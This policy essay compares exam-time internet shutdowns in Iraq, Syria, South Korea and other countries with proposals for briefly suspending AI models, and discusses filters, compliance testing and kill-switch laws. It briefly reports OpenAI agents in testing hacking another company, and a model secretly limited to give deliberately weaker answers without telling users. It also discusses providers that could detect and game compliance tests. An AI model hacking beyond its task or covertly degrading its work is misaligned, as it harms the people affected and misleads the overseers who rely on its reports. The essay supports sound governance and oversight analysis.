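The suspensions in the last two rows both involve AI, but they can differ greatly in how much they harm people who are not their target. When Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, a company using them to review contracts lost access because of a dispute about cybersecurity. A function suspension would have let that company keep its access, if Anthropic could separate the dangerous requests from the rest.

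The total loss from a function suspension may still be large if millions of people each lose a few minutes. But most of them can postpone the task or find another way to do it. The worst losses fall on people who can do neither, such as a novice programmer with work due that afternoon or a student who relies on photo tools to read printed text.

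## Why exam shutdowns persist, narrow or end

Few governments have clearly stopped exam shutdowns. Iraq's government has responded to years of public complaints by shortening its shutdowns instead of ending them. Other governments have replaced network cuts with app blocks, stopped for a year and started again, or adopted a technical solution but kept cutting the network.

Most dates in the table come from Access Now. Iraq's first date comes from The Record, and IBTimes UK's *Syria's mysterious internet blackout solved* describes Syria's early exam shutdowns.

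| Country | First known exam shutdown | Form at first | Later changes | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 2015 | Network cuts | Brief refusal in 2023; cuts shortened from 2025 | Continues, with a digital replacement promised |
| Syria | By 2016 | National network cuts | Encrypted exam delivery from 2021; mobile-only policy in 2025 | No confirmed national cut; local cuts possible |
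| Algeria | 2016 | Social media blocks or national cuts (accounts differ) | App blocks in recent years | Unclear |
| Jordan | 2015 | App blocks near exam halls | None in 2023; resumed in 2024; cell towers switched off in 2025 | Unclear |
| Sudan | By 2021 | Network cuts | Planned cut apparently dropped in 2024; mobile cuts in 2025 | Ten cuts in April |
| Mauritania | 2019 | Internet and social media cut for ten hours a day | Three cuts in 2024 | Unclear; none counted in 2025 |
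| Kenya | 2023 | Telegram block | Repeated in 2024 and 2025 | Unclear |
| India | By 2016 | Mobile internet cuts in some states | Courts intervened in 2022 and 2024 | National Telegram block in June |
| South Korea | 2026 | Public Wi-Fi off near exam halls | None yet | Used in November |

Access Now records daily internet cuts in Mauritania during the school-leaving exams of June 2019, although Kreitem describes the country's 2024 exam shutdowns as its first. The 2024 shutdowns came soon after a 22-day blackout over post-election protests, so the authorities had recent experience of cutting access.

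### How five countries changed course

Iraq came closest to ending its exam shutdowns in 2023, when the communications ministry refused to cut the network, but the cabinet overruled it and the cuts had resumed by June. Kreitem counted 55 cuts in Iraq that year, nine more than in 2024, so the refusal evidently did little to reduce the total.

Iraq has made more progress in shortening the cuts, from two hours to 90 minutes and then to 50. Over a round of 15 exams, that reduces the time offline from 30 hours to 12.5. Shafaq News attributes the reduction to growing criticism of the economic damage and disruption to daily life. A member of parliament, Uday Al-Zamili, said the cabinet had acted because officials "saw the suffering with their own eyes". Salam Al-Maliki, a former transport minister, was more cautious, saying that earlier governments had also begun with popular decisions and then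 struggled to implement them.

But shorter cuts may reduce the pressure to finish the digital system that the communications minister, Mustafa Sanad, has promised as a replacement. A business that loses 50 minutes before most customers are awake has less reason to complain than one that loses two hours.

Syria had a technical replacement much earlier. Its education ministry adopted an encrypted system for delivering exams in 2021, according to Access Now. That June the education minister, Darem Tabbaa, promised to end exam shutdowns from the 2021–22 school year, SMEX reported. Yet in August 2022 the state telecoms company published another schedule of cuts, this time saying the education ministry wanted to counter "cyber intrusions and attacks" on the exams. Encryption should have made stolen files useless, but digital delivery may have given officials a new danger to worry about.

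The cuts continued under Bashar al-Assad until 2024, when they lasted up to five hours. Access Now reports that a woman and her three children died in a fire near Damascus during one shutdown, after emergency reports failed to reach the fire brigade in time.

Rebels overthrew Assad that December, but the new government ordered its own mobile-only cuts the following summer and promised to compensate users, according to the Internet Society. Access Now's *Blocking millions in MENA* (2026) calls this the same tactic used under Assad. That is a fair description of the method, but the announced cuts were much shorter than Assad's, at 45 minutes.

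Accounts of Syria's 2026 exams conflict. The communications ministry had decided to leave the network on. But on 5 June the mobile operator Syriatel told Verify-Sy, a Syrian fact-checking platform, that it would cut phone and internet service in unspecified areas from midnight until 9:00 the next morning. Syriatel said the communications ministry had requested the cut in cooperation with the education ministry. The fact-checkers rated the claim "not verifiable", according to CIMPLE Explorer (2026), a database of fact-checks.

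Ohlsen's review of notable disruptions from April to June lists none in Syria, so there was probably no national shutdown. But local overnight shutdowns are quite possible and would be hard to detect from outside. If they happened, Syria's apparently leak-free exams are weaker evidence that a country can manage without any shutdown.

Algeria's policy also became narrower. Access Now reported in 2025 that the country began with national shutdowns in 2016, but in 2024 it had described that year's measures as social media blocks. Both accounts describe the measures as a reaction to school-leaving exams. The 2025 account adds that Algeria recently shifted to blocking messaging apps during exam hours. In 2025, many people noticed little or no effect.

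Algeria's education minister has acknowledged using internet cuts against cheating. According to Access Now, the minister said the country would adopt alternatives to shutdowns and blocking if they did not harm businesses and merchants. That condition suggests the government is particularly concerned about commercial losses.

Jordan is the clearest case of exam restrictions returning after a pause. It blocked apps near exam halls for eight years, reported no restrictions in 2023, and resumed the blocks in 2024. The telecoms regulator said the blocks would prevent cheating and leaks and protect the credibility of the results. Even after a year without restrictions, nothing committed the government to keeping the apps available.

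Sudan has moved in the opposite direction. Authorities announced a shutdown for the December 2024 exams, which the civil war had delayed, but nobody reported one. Four mobile cuts followed in July 2025, and ten cuts in April 2026 affected all the main local networks. A government can therefore widen the practice after apparently abandoning it, especially during a war, when it may have other reasons to control communications.

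### Why education ministries keep asking

An education ministry that requests a shutdown gets most of the political benefit and suffers very little of the harm. The public blames the minister responsible for the exam if a paper leaks, whereas the losses from a shutdown fall on millions of people, who direct many of their complaints to the communications ministry or the telecom operators.

A simple model makes the difference clear. Let *p* be the amount by which a shutdown reduces the chance of a leak that discredits the exam. For the education ministry, a shutdown is worth requesting when:

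p × the ministry's loss from a scandal > the complaints that reach the ministry

For the public, it is worth having when:

p × candidates' loss from a scandal > everyone's loss from the shutdown

The same value of *p* can satisfy the first condition and fail the second. A minister who could lose office over a leak may want a shutdown even if it reduces the risk only slightly, because the ministry doesn't compensate a driver who loses fares or a patient who can't send a message.

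Most people also have little reason to organise against a shutdown. The estimate based on West's formula put the cost of a 90-minute cut at about 12 cents per Iraqi. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups struggle to organise when each member has little at stake. An exam ministry can press its case more easily because it is a single body with one request and a close interest in the result.

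President Ahmed al-Sharaa phoned Syria's education minister on the first day of the 2026 exams to check how they were going, according to SANA. When the exams ended, the minister presented their secrecy as a guarantee of justice and equal opportunity, SANA reported. A minister in that position has a strong incentive to take every available precaution, including ones that may not work.

Experience rarely shows whether a shutdown was necessary, because officials can credit it if no exam paper leaks and argue that it should have started earlier if one does. The only way to find out is to leave the network on, and the education ministry takes the blame if that goes wrong.

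This also explains why communications ministries are more sceptical of shutdowns. Iraq's communications ministry had to announce the cuts and answer for them, but got little credit when an exam ran smoothly. Its refusal in 2023 failed because the cabinet made the final decision, and a national exam scandal would have been a problem for every minister.

### What a cancelled exam costs

Governments have a serious case for protecting exams, though they often argue it poorly. When India cancelled its medical entrance exam in May 2026, about 2.2 million candidates faced a retest seven weeks after the first attempt. Those who had done well without cheating had to do so again. Many would have needed to pay for more travel and tutoring, and universities couldn't use the original results to admit students.

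A leak can also do harm when the exam goes ahead. Candidates who buy the paper can take university places from others who couldn't afford it or refused to cheat. Poorer families may depend especially on a fair exam because they can't offer their children connections or an expensive alternative abroad. A ministry can rationally accept a short interruption for everyone to prevent that harm.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Iraq held eight middle school exams from 20 May 2026, with about 900,000 candidates and a 90-minute internet cut for each exam. For these exams, the table combines two of the earlier cost estimates, $5.5 million and $260,000 per cut, with invented losses for each candidate if the government had to cancel the exams.

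| Cost of one cut | Loss per candidate from cancellation | Reduction in the chance of cancellation needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $5.5 million | $100 | 49 percentage points |
| $5.5 million | $1,000 | 4.9 percentage points |
| $260,000 | $100 | 2.3 percentage points |
| $260,000 | $1,000 | 0.2 percentage points |

Suppose that, without shutdowns, a leak would force a cancellation once every 20 years, which is a 5% chance each year. A shutdown can reduce that chance by at most 5 percentage points, so it isn't worthwhile in the first case, and it breaks even in the second only if it prevents almost every such leak. In the other two cases, a shutdown could be worthwhile even if it usually fails to prevent them.

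This calculation favors shutdowns by comparing them with doing nothing, when a ministry should compare them with spending the same money on better guards, cameras or printers. It also leaves out rare but terrible losses, such as the deaths in the Syrian fire. Leaving out leaks that damage an exam without leading to a cancellation has the opposite effect, making shutdowns look less useful. Still, the calculation shows why a government can reasonably reject the claim that shutdowns are obviously irrational, and why it ought to collect better evidence after a decade of using them.

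### What the campaign, businesses and courts changed

The #NoExamShutdown campaign has probably done more to document exam shutdowns than to stop them. In 2024 it sent open letters to decision-makers in Syria, Iraq and Jordan, but all three countries imposed restrictions that year, and the campaign's overall count rose. In Iraq, campaigners delivered a letter to the communications ministry's office, which acknowledged it but went ahead with the cuts.

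Access Now documented 11 exam shutdowns in 2021, eight in 2022 and 12 in 2023, so its older totals don't show a steady decline either. Its latest review of the region, *#NoExamShutdown* (2026), is subtitled "One step forward, another step back". The organisation says public pressure and advocacy may have contributed to Algeria's move away from national cuts. It is right to be cautious, since businesses were complaining too.

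The campaign's records still matter because governments rarely publish their own. A sceptical communications ministry can cite them in cabinet, and they make broken promises easier to spot. Without them, it would be much harder to tell that Iraq had more shutdowns in the year it supposedly resisted them than in the next.

Economic complaints have had more visible results, but they tend to change the form of a shutdown rather than end it. A government can satisfy many businesses by cutting the network early in the morning or exempting banks. According to Salar, the Kurdistan Region's one-hour cuts in 2026 combined the two. These concessions help the businesses most able to complain, but a small trader with a phone benefits only from the timing.

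Indian courts went further and twice stopped a shutdown during an exam. The legal basis was *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, a Supreme Court case about the communications blackout that began in Kashmir in August 2019. In January 2020 the court held that authorities must publish shutdown orders so that people can challenge them, may not suspend the internet indefinitely, and must keep any restriction proportionate.

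For an exam shutdown, proportionality means asking whether:

- the state has a legitimate aim, such as a fair exam;
- cutting the internet is a suitable way to achieve that aim;
- a less restrictive measure would do the job;
- the benefit justifies the harm to everyone affected.

The third question is usually the hardest for a government to answer. If a school board could deliver papers later or search candidates more carefully, the government has to explain why those measures wouldn't be enough. The Supreme Court gave lower courts a test they could apply to later shutdowns, though it did not itself restore the internet in Kashmir.

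West Bengal suspended mobile internet in parts of several districts during the hours of the Class 10 exams. The state's order did not mention the exams and instead cited intelligence about possible unlawful activity. On 10 March 2022 the Calcutta High Court suspended the order, finding that the state had not shown a public emergency or met the proportionality test. Users got their service back for the remaining exam days.

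The Jharkhand High Court at first declined to intervene in a shutdown on 21 September 2024, the first day of a recruitment exam for state jobs, after officials described a cut of a few hours to mobile internet only. The next morning the state cut wired connections too. The judges held a special Sunday hearing, ordered the state to restore service and told it not to suspend the internet for another exam without the court's permission while the case continued.

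The court apparently lost patience with Jharkhand's government because the government exceeded the limits it had just described. The court might have allowed a precisely defined shutdown. The two orders also applied only within their own states, and Access Now reports that Rajasthan imposed exam restrictions in 2024, two years after the Calcutta ruling. In June 2026 the Delhi High Court accepted a much longer national block on Telegram as proportionate.

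Exam shutdowns are hard to challenge in court because a 50-minute cut is over before a lawyer can reach a courtroom. Judges could help in West Bengal and Jharkhand because more exam sessions were still to come. To challenge a cut effectively, opponents have to get the whole season's schedule in advance or ask the court for a rule covering future exams, like the one the Jharkhand judges issued.

### How South Korea guarded its halls

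In November 2026, South Korea responded to a sudden fear of AI cheating by tightening security in and around its exam halls. On Sunday 15 November, four days before the university entrance exam, the top scorer in a national exam for tax accountants admitted using a miniature camera and generative AI to cheat. The next day, the prime minister, Han Seong-sook, discussed new precautions for the entrance exam's 1,312 sites at an emergency meeting, according to *Gov't seeks to block public Wi-Fi at college entrance test sites* (Bahk, 2026).

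The government asked the three mobile carriers to turn off public Wi-Fi and their own Wi-Fi services within 100 metres of every exam site, from 18:00 the day before the exam until 18:00 on exam day. *Wi-Fi blocked near test sites, only pencils allowed* (Jhoo, 2026) reports that officials had to request cooperation separately from central and local government, education offices and the carriers, because they all ran different networks. Operators mostly stopped the equipment from broadcasting network names, but they also cut some of its internet lines and switched off older equipment by hand.

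Mobile data stayed on, so cheats could still get online. The tax exam cheat had checked the AI's answers on a smartphone, and a phone can share its mobile connection with a hidden camera. Private routers also remained available. Devices that have saved a network's name may still connect when the name is hidden, although the operators may have disabled more than the name. The Wi-Fi cut probably hindered only people who had no other connection.

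Hürriyet Daily News' *South Koreans sit key college exam mired in cheating scandal* reports that South Korean authorities also doubled the number of supervisors and sent three alerts to phones nationwide, one ten minutes before the exam and two in the afternoon, so that a smuggled phone might sound. They offered informants rewards of $75,000, an idea Hürriyet Daily News' *South Korea to disable public Wi-Fi for exam* credits to the president. Students caught cheating faced a ten-year ban and possible prosecution, according to CNA's *South Koreans sit key college exam mired in cheating scandal* (2026).

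A reward for reporting cheating can deter people a network cut can't stop, such as an accomplice outside the hall or a teacher who has accepted a bribe, because they now have to worry that a friend will report them. The carriers also said they would give investigators records, including access times and locations, on lawful request, and the prime minister ordered the education ministry to keep the previous year's papers for an inquiry. These steps let officials punish cheating after the exam, when they have more time than supervisors do during it.

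Candidates bore most of the burden. Proctors checked their glasses in every session, and some people were replacing horn-rimmed frames to avoid suspicion, according to one student in *Students resentful of chaos caused by AI cheating fears* (Park, 2026). Officials allowed candidates to bring only graphite pencils and advised them against buttoned clothes, which could hide a camera. Another student complained that the rules kept changing and it was hard to know what to pack.

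This is fairer than disconnecting an entire country, because the people who are inconvenienced also benefit from an honest exam. It may also be easier to correct, since candidates and parents know whom to blame for a bad rule. But people can still press for stronger measures. Some of the students Park interviewed thought the precautions were inadequate, and one had wanted the exam postponed.

The measures may have been partly for show. The teachers' federation pointed out that proctors were being called up two days beforehand and trained the next day. It doubted that this would prepare them to recognise sophisticated cheating. The education minister, Choi Kyo-jin, could not guarantee that the proctors would detect every case. Nobody has yet measured how much cheating the package prevented, and because so many changes were made in the same week, the effect of the Wi-Fi cut will be hard to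 separate from that of the extra supervisors.

### Cameras and computer-based exams

Romania and Indonesia provide much better evidence on securing the exam itself. Both countries introduced measures at different times in different places, so researchers could compare results before and after, using other areas as a control.

Fraud was widespread in Romania's school-leaving exam, including collusion between students and teachers. In 2011 the government began a campaign against it, threatening tougher punishments and installing cameras in exam rooms. Some counties had cameras that year, and the rest got them in 2012. The national pass rate fell from about 80% in 2009 to below 50% by 2011.

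*Fighting Corruption in Education* (Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut, 2017) compared the counties to separate the effect of the cameras from that of the national campaign. It found that monitoring combined with a believable threat of punishment reduced fraud. The national pass rate fell by more than the effect of the cameras alone, because the threat of punishment applied everywhere and the exams may also have differed from year to year.

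Poorer students' results fell more than better-off students' results, and their chances of entering an elite university declined. Better-off families may have been able to replace cheating with private tutoring, though the exam results alone can't prove that. A fairer exam can therefore leave disadvantaged students worse off if their schools haven't taught them the material. This doesn't mean corruption served them better, but a government introducing cameras should expect to provide extra teaching as well.

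Between 2015 and 2019, Indonesian schools gradually moved national exams from paper to computers. The computers drew questions from a central bank and gave students different versions, so a copied answer was less useful. Teachers also no longer handled paper answer sheets, so they lost an opportunity to change students' answers.

Berkhout, Pradhan and colleagues (2024), in *Using technology to prevent fraud in high stakes national school examinations*, found that average scores fell by about 0.4 standard deviations when a school switched to computer-based exams, enough to move a student from the middle of the old results to about the 34th percentile. The fall was greatest in schools whose earlier answers had shown suspicious patterns, which strongly suggests that much of it came from less cheating. Unfamiliarity with computers could explain a general decline, but not why those schools lost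 the most.

Scores later recovered, which Berkhout and colleagues interpret as a sign that teachers and students put more effort into learning once cheating became harder. Students may also have become used to the computers or found new ways to cheat, so the cause of the recovery is less clear than the cause of the original fall.

The Romanian and Indonesian programmes targeted fraud by people inside the exam system, which a network shutdown does almost nothing to stop. They also had a measurable effect on exam results, which nobody has shown for an exam shutdown. The comparison is imperfect because both countries had a great deal of cheating to remove, and an exam that is already well guarded would probably improve less.

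| Measure | What it makes harder | Measured effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and punishment, Romania | Collusion in the exam room | Less fraud and lower scores | Wider gap between poor and better-off students |
| Computer-based exams, Indonesia | Copying, shared answer keys, altered papers | Scores down about 0.4 standard deviations | Schools need computers and reliable power |
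| Wi-Fi cuts and extra checks, South Korea | Outside help through hidden devices | None published | Mobile data still works |
| Printing at exam centres, planned in Iraq | Leaks before the exam | Not yet tested nationally | A failed printer can delay an exam |

Iraq's plan to print exam papers at the centres targets the right weakness, but it would replace one risk with another. If printers or power failed at 1% of the 7,000 centres, 70 would not have exam papers on time, affecting about 9,000 candidates at average centre sizes. The education ministry would need spare printers, generators and perhaps an emergency exam paper kept under guard. It would also need a working connection to the centres when the government now cuts the network.

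Iraq could test this gradually, starting with a minor exam in one province, with sealed papers as a backup and the internet left on. If printing worked for a full season, the ministry could extend it to the next province. If the ministry instead launched it nationally on the first day of finals, a single failure would give officials good reason to return to shutdowns.

### What makes a shutdown last

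The clearest warning sign is a ministry that can request a shutdown without paying for it. In Iraq and Syria, the education ministry made the request and the rest of the country lost service. A modest reform would charge the cost to the exam budget, including compensation for users, which Syria promised in 2025. Even if the charge were inaccurate, officials would have to compare a shutdown with alternatives such as cameras or better transport.

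A second sign is that the exam system still depends on thousands of people handling one secret paper. As long as it does, each new minister will fear a leak. Syria's experience after 2021 shows that buying a new delivery system isn't enough. Officials also have to trust it, and someone has to cancel the shutdown it was supposed to replace.

Countries are also more likely to keep a measure if they can repeat it without another public debate. A timetable, last year's notice and operators who know the routine make the next shutdown easy to approve. In Iraq, exam shutdowns began as an extraordinary measure, but by 2025 they made up six of the seven shutdowns that Access Now counted there.

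Short, predictable shutdowns seem easier to sustain than broad ones. Iraq has kept its cuts by shortening them, Algeria has moved to blocking particular apps, and Jordan resumed restrictions on a small scale. Shorter cuts cause less economic harm and leave little time for a court challenge. Advance notice makes protest less likely because businesses can plan around the cuts.

But the pattern does not always hold. Syria kept imposing hours-long national cuts for years under Assad, when public opposition had little influence, and Sudan's restrictions became broader during a war. There are too few countries to separate the effect of a shutdown's length from the effect of the kind of government that orders it. Narrowing a measure probably helps it survive mainly where businesses, courts or other ministries can push back.

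## Applying the record to short suspensions of AI models

A government could briefly suspend an AI function the public uses, a whole public model, a company's internal use of a model, or a *training run* (the weeks of computation that produce a new model). Exam shutdowns and China's gaokao restrictions are a useful guide to the first two, because they also took a service away from the public for a few hours. They offer almost no guidance on internal use or training, because no known exam order has tried to stop a company from using its own equipment for its own work.

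| Target | Who holds the switch | What an outsider can observe | What keeps running | Stopping and restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public function | The provider | Whether test requests succeed | The rest of the model | Turn a filter on, then off |
| Public model | The provider, and cloud companies that resell it | Whether the model answers at all | The provider's other models | Refuse all requests; customers may have to switch back themselves |
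| Internal use | The company's own managers | Almost nothing without inspectors or records | All public products | Close staff and automated access; then find the unfinished jobs |
| Training run | The developer and the data centre's operator | Perhaps a change in power use | All existing models | Save progress and stop; reload the saved copy |

### Public functions and whole models

Providers already restrict single functions. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent questions on some topics to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected this to happen in less than 5% of sessions and warned that the safeguards would sometimes reroute harmless requests. A temporary suspension could use the same mechanism with a start and end time.

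Building a new filter takes longer than using an existing one. After the US government's order of 12 June, Anthropic trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks users' requests and the model's answers, to block the technique that had alarmed officials. The company announced the classifier 18 days after the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier stopped the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. A government that wants to suspend a task tomorrow should therefore choose one that providers can already recognise, or accept a cruder block, such as Kimi's refusal of every image during the gaokao.

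Sending blocked requests to a weaker model doesn't help if that model can do the task too. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. An order should therefore name the task and require all of a provider's models to refuse it.

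The order against Fable 5 also shows how long it takes to withdraw a whole model without preparation. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, ran a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came at 9:57 p.m., and the next attempt failed at 9:59, more than four and a half hours after the order arrived. A four-hour suspension starting at 5:21 would have ended before Willison lost access.

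The company probably spent much of that delay deciding how to comply with an order that covered only foreign users. A company with a tested plan could act much faster.

Restoring access also took several steps. Fable returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, but the company promised only to restore it to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as quickly as possible. Some customers then had to make changes themselves. The software company Cosmic had moved its customers' AI agents to Opus 4.8, and they stayed there until someone switched them back, according to Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*.

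### AI agents interrupted partway through a task

An AI agent carries out a long task in many steps, using other software as it goes. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional case study, describes how the software company Cognition leaves Fable agents working overnight. A four-hour suspension could interrupt many such tasks. If customers start 100 agents an hour and each task takes ten hours, about 1,000 agents will be mid-task when the suspension begins. If each task takes five minutes, only about eight will be.

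The provider can stop an agent at once, let it finish its current step, or hand the task to another model. An immediate stop could leave a customer's database half converted to a new format. Letting the agent finish its step avoids this, but that step might be what the government wants to prevent.

Handing over the task lets work continue, and Cosmic says its customers had no downtime. But an agent that keeps running may still do the job badly. Cognition reported that an earlier Opus model completed a database migration but introduced a series of subtle bugs. Cognition was praising a newer product, so its account may be one-sided, but it is a good reason to prefer a pause to an unannounced substitute.

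*Claude Fable 5 Is Most Consequential Where Software Is Built*, by the technology research firm Futurum Group, advises watching whether customers can see when a model changes mid-task. It adds that Anthropic refunds part of the cost of repeating a request, but customers still lose the time.

When only one function is suspended, most agents should carry on normally. But the filter has to check every step, because an agent that starts with a harmless instruction may need the suspended function six hours later. Ideally, the provider would then save the agent's work, tell the owner why the agent stopped and resume the task automatically when the suspension ended.

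### Internal use and training runs

The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, but the company did not explain what its American staff could still do with the models. The order also raised questions for Anthropic's customers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether their AI tools needed controls based on users' nationality.

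To suspend a model internally, managers would have to close staff accounts, which is probably the easy part, and find automated jobs that run without anyone logging in. Deciding whether to exempt safety researchers would also be hard. They need to use the model to test its safeguards, but an inspector may struggle to distinguish a test of whether the model can break into a computer from research on breaking into computers.

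A training run is easier to pause. Developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, so they can stop after a save and resume from the same point. In a hypothetical example, a four-hour pause that left 100,000 chips idle would cost $1.2 million at $3 per chip-hour.

A four-hour pause in training achieves very little by itself. It delays a 90-day run by about 0.2%, and it prevents no public misuse because the public doesn't have the model yet. An exam shutdown works, if at all, because the danger passes within hours. A pause in training is useful only if someone uses the time, for example to examine the model, or if the unfinished model is itself doing something dangerous.

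### A four-hour suspension at five providers

Suppose a company plans to publish an urgent update at noon on Wednesday to fix a flaw in a program that controls water pumps. Once the update is public, attackers can compare it with the old version, find the flaw and attack any water utility that hasn't installed the update. An AI model could make that comparison much faster. The government wants the country's five largest AI providers to refuse this work from 12:00 to 16:00, while the utilities install the update. Assume the law lets the government send each provider a separate binding order.

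A short suspension suits this hypothetical case for the same reason it suits an exam. Attacking the flaw is far less useful once the utilities have fixed it, so delaying attackers by a few hours may be enough.

The order first has to define the prohibited task. For example, it could bar a model from helping anyone identify what a particular update changed, find the flaw it repairs or write code that exploits the flaw. The ban should apply to typed requests, uploaded files and each step of an agent's work. The order should also list what remains available, including help with installing the update and with security work on other software.

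At noon, the government can give providers digital fingerprints of the two versions so that their filters can detect uploaded copies. Chinese companies had no such fingerprints during the gaokao because the exam paper was still secret. Fingerprints won't catch someone who pastes in a few lines at a time, so the filters also need to detect requests about the program.

The providers need perhaps two days to build and test their filters, but announcing the suspension publicly on Monday would give attackers the same two days to find another model. The government could warn the providers confidentially, without describing the flaw, and tell the public at noon. The public would get less notice than Iraq gives for an exam shutdown, but far fewer people would lose anything.

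Exemptions have to be ready before the suspension starts. The software company, the utilities and the national cybersecurity agency may need the suspended function more than anyone else that afternoon. The providers could approve a list of exempt accounts on Tuesday, but they should keep it short because an attacker who steals one of these accounts can keep using the function.

To start together, all five providers install the filter in advance and set it to activate at 12:00. Cloud companies that resell the models do the same. By 12:05, each provider confirms to one government contact that the filter is on. The providers don't need to talk to each other.

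### Checking with test queries

The government can check compliance by sending prohibited requests from ordinary accounts and counting how many succeed. Suppose that a share *p* of all such requests gets through. The chance that none of *n* independent tests gets through is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 1% and *n* is 300, this chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A clean result from 300 tests would therefore be surprising if the true pass rate were 1% or more. Setting the formula equal to 5% gives a convenient approximation, known as the rule of three:

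Upper bound on p, with 95% confidence ≈ 3 ÷ n

If 30 tests produce no failures, the government can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 10%. Getting that limit down to 0.1% would take 3,000 tests without a failure. To be 95% confident that all five providers have failure rates below 1%, the government would need about 460 tests without a failure at each provider.

The tests have to be independent. If officials send each of 30 questions ten times to a filter that treats identical questions the same way, they have run only 30 tests. They should vary the wording, language, file type, device and account. During the gaokao restrictions, for example, Doubao gave different replies to the same picture on an iPhone and a Huawei phone.

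Even a 1% pass rate gives a user who makes 50 independent attempts about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. The bound also applies only to requests like the ones officials tried, and an attacker may think of a better one.

A dishonest provider could recognise the tests and refuse only those requests. Volkswagen similarly fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Officials can make the tests harder to recognise by using accounts with a normal history and asking independent researchers to run some of them.

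Refusals aren't always visible either. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic had secretly restricted the model's usefulness for AI research. Willison notes that the policy was to "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. Anthropic apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. The original restriction would have made a simple test unreliable, because an answer can look complete and still be deliberately poor. A relevant expert has to judge whether the answers that get through would help an attacker.

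Test queries also reveal nothing about what a provider's own staff are doing with the model.

### Restoring the function and publishing the results

At 16:00 the filters switch off automatically unless the government issues a new order with its own reasons and end time. Officials then check that each provider has restored the function by sending harmless requests that the filters might have blocked. Providers also resume paused agents and tell the agents' owners.

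The government should publish the results within a few weeks, once describing the tests no longer helps attackers. The table uses invented results to show what the main part of the report might contain. In this example, officials sent each provider 300 prohibited requests, one every 48 seconds over the four hours, along with 300 harmless ones.

| Provider | Filter took effect | Prohibited requests that got through | Upper bound on pass rate | Harmless requests refused | Function restored |
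|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12:00 | 0 | 1.0% | 6 | 16:02 |
| B | 12:00 | 0 | 1.0% | 90 | 16:01 |
| C | 12:00 | 3 | 2.6% | 3 | 16:04 |
| D | 12:19 | 24 | About 11% | 5 | 16:02 |
| E | 12:00 | 0 | 1.0% | 4 | 09:10 the next day |

Provider B stopped every test but also refused 30% of the harmless requests, so its result is worse than A's. D needs to fix its timer, but its filter may work well, because 24 is about the number of tests officials would have sent before the filter took effect. E's four-hour suspension lasted 21 hours, which officials would have missed if they had stopped testing at 16:00.

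The report should also give the total number of refusals, the number of interrupted agents and any known attacks on the utilities.

### Proposals for halting AI

Several proposals would give governments much stronger powers than this. They differ mainly in who would hold the switch.

In July 2026, US representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI agents in testing hacked another technology company, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. The Office of Rep. Lieu says these companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off users' access, suspend risky accounts or uses, and shut the system down completely.

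Ignoring an emergency order under the bill could cost a company up to $20 million a day. That is less than three hours of Anthropic's average revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine alone might not deter a company that size. The bill is also written for cases where a large company still controls the dangerous model, so it would do little about an open-weight copy run by a small host.

Under an amendment proposed in Britain, data centre operators would need systems that could carry out a shutdown order and would hold emergency exercises, according to TechRound. The government would give them notice where possible, and they could challenge its decision in the High Court. After an incident, a data centre would need monitoring and other protective measures before it restarted.

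A data centre operator can stop a training run or internal use without the developer's help. But the same building may serve unrelated customers, and a popular model probably runs in several buildings. TechRound warns that startups may need stronger oversight systems much earlier in their development.

Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its dispute with the government shows why a process matters, since they disagreed about whether the technique was dangerous at all. But a full hearing could easily take longer than a four-hour emergency. A law could solve this by allowing a very short suspension without a hearing and requiring one before any extension.

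The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, wants a lasting international halt to the development of AI much smarter than humans. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for those above 10²². Countries would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth) into monitored facilities. American and Chinese inspectors would work on site, and an international technical body could pause a run it found alarming.

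These limits are very strict. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as much computation as the treaty would allow. The treaty mainly targets training, since people could still use existing models, and exam shutdowns offer the least evidence about training.

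The treaty assumes that governments can find nearly all the relevant chips and monitor how they are used. Scher and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is difficult to verify whether AI work is harmless or dangerous. They also list serious drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the loss of the US lead, leaks of sensitive information and some risk of authoritarian abuse. They concede that the political will doesn't yet exist.

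MIRI replies that a crisis could change this quickly. That is plausible, but the treaty would not help in the first hours of the crisis that made it possible. Even once in force, it would give governments five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation.

Other proposals focus on preparing the means to halt AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, distinguishes a "Halt" (a global moratorium) from an "Off Switch" (the technology, laws and institutions that would make one possible). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to prevent training runs above a set size. People who disagree about whether to halt AI could still agree to build the capacity to do it, though some will worry that governments would misuse it.

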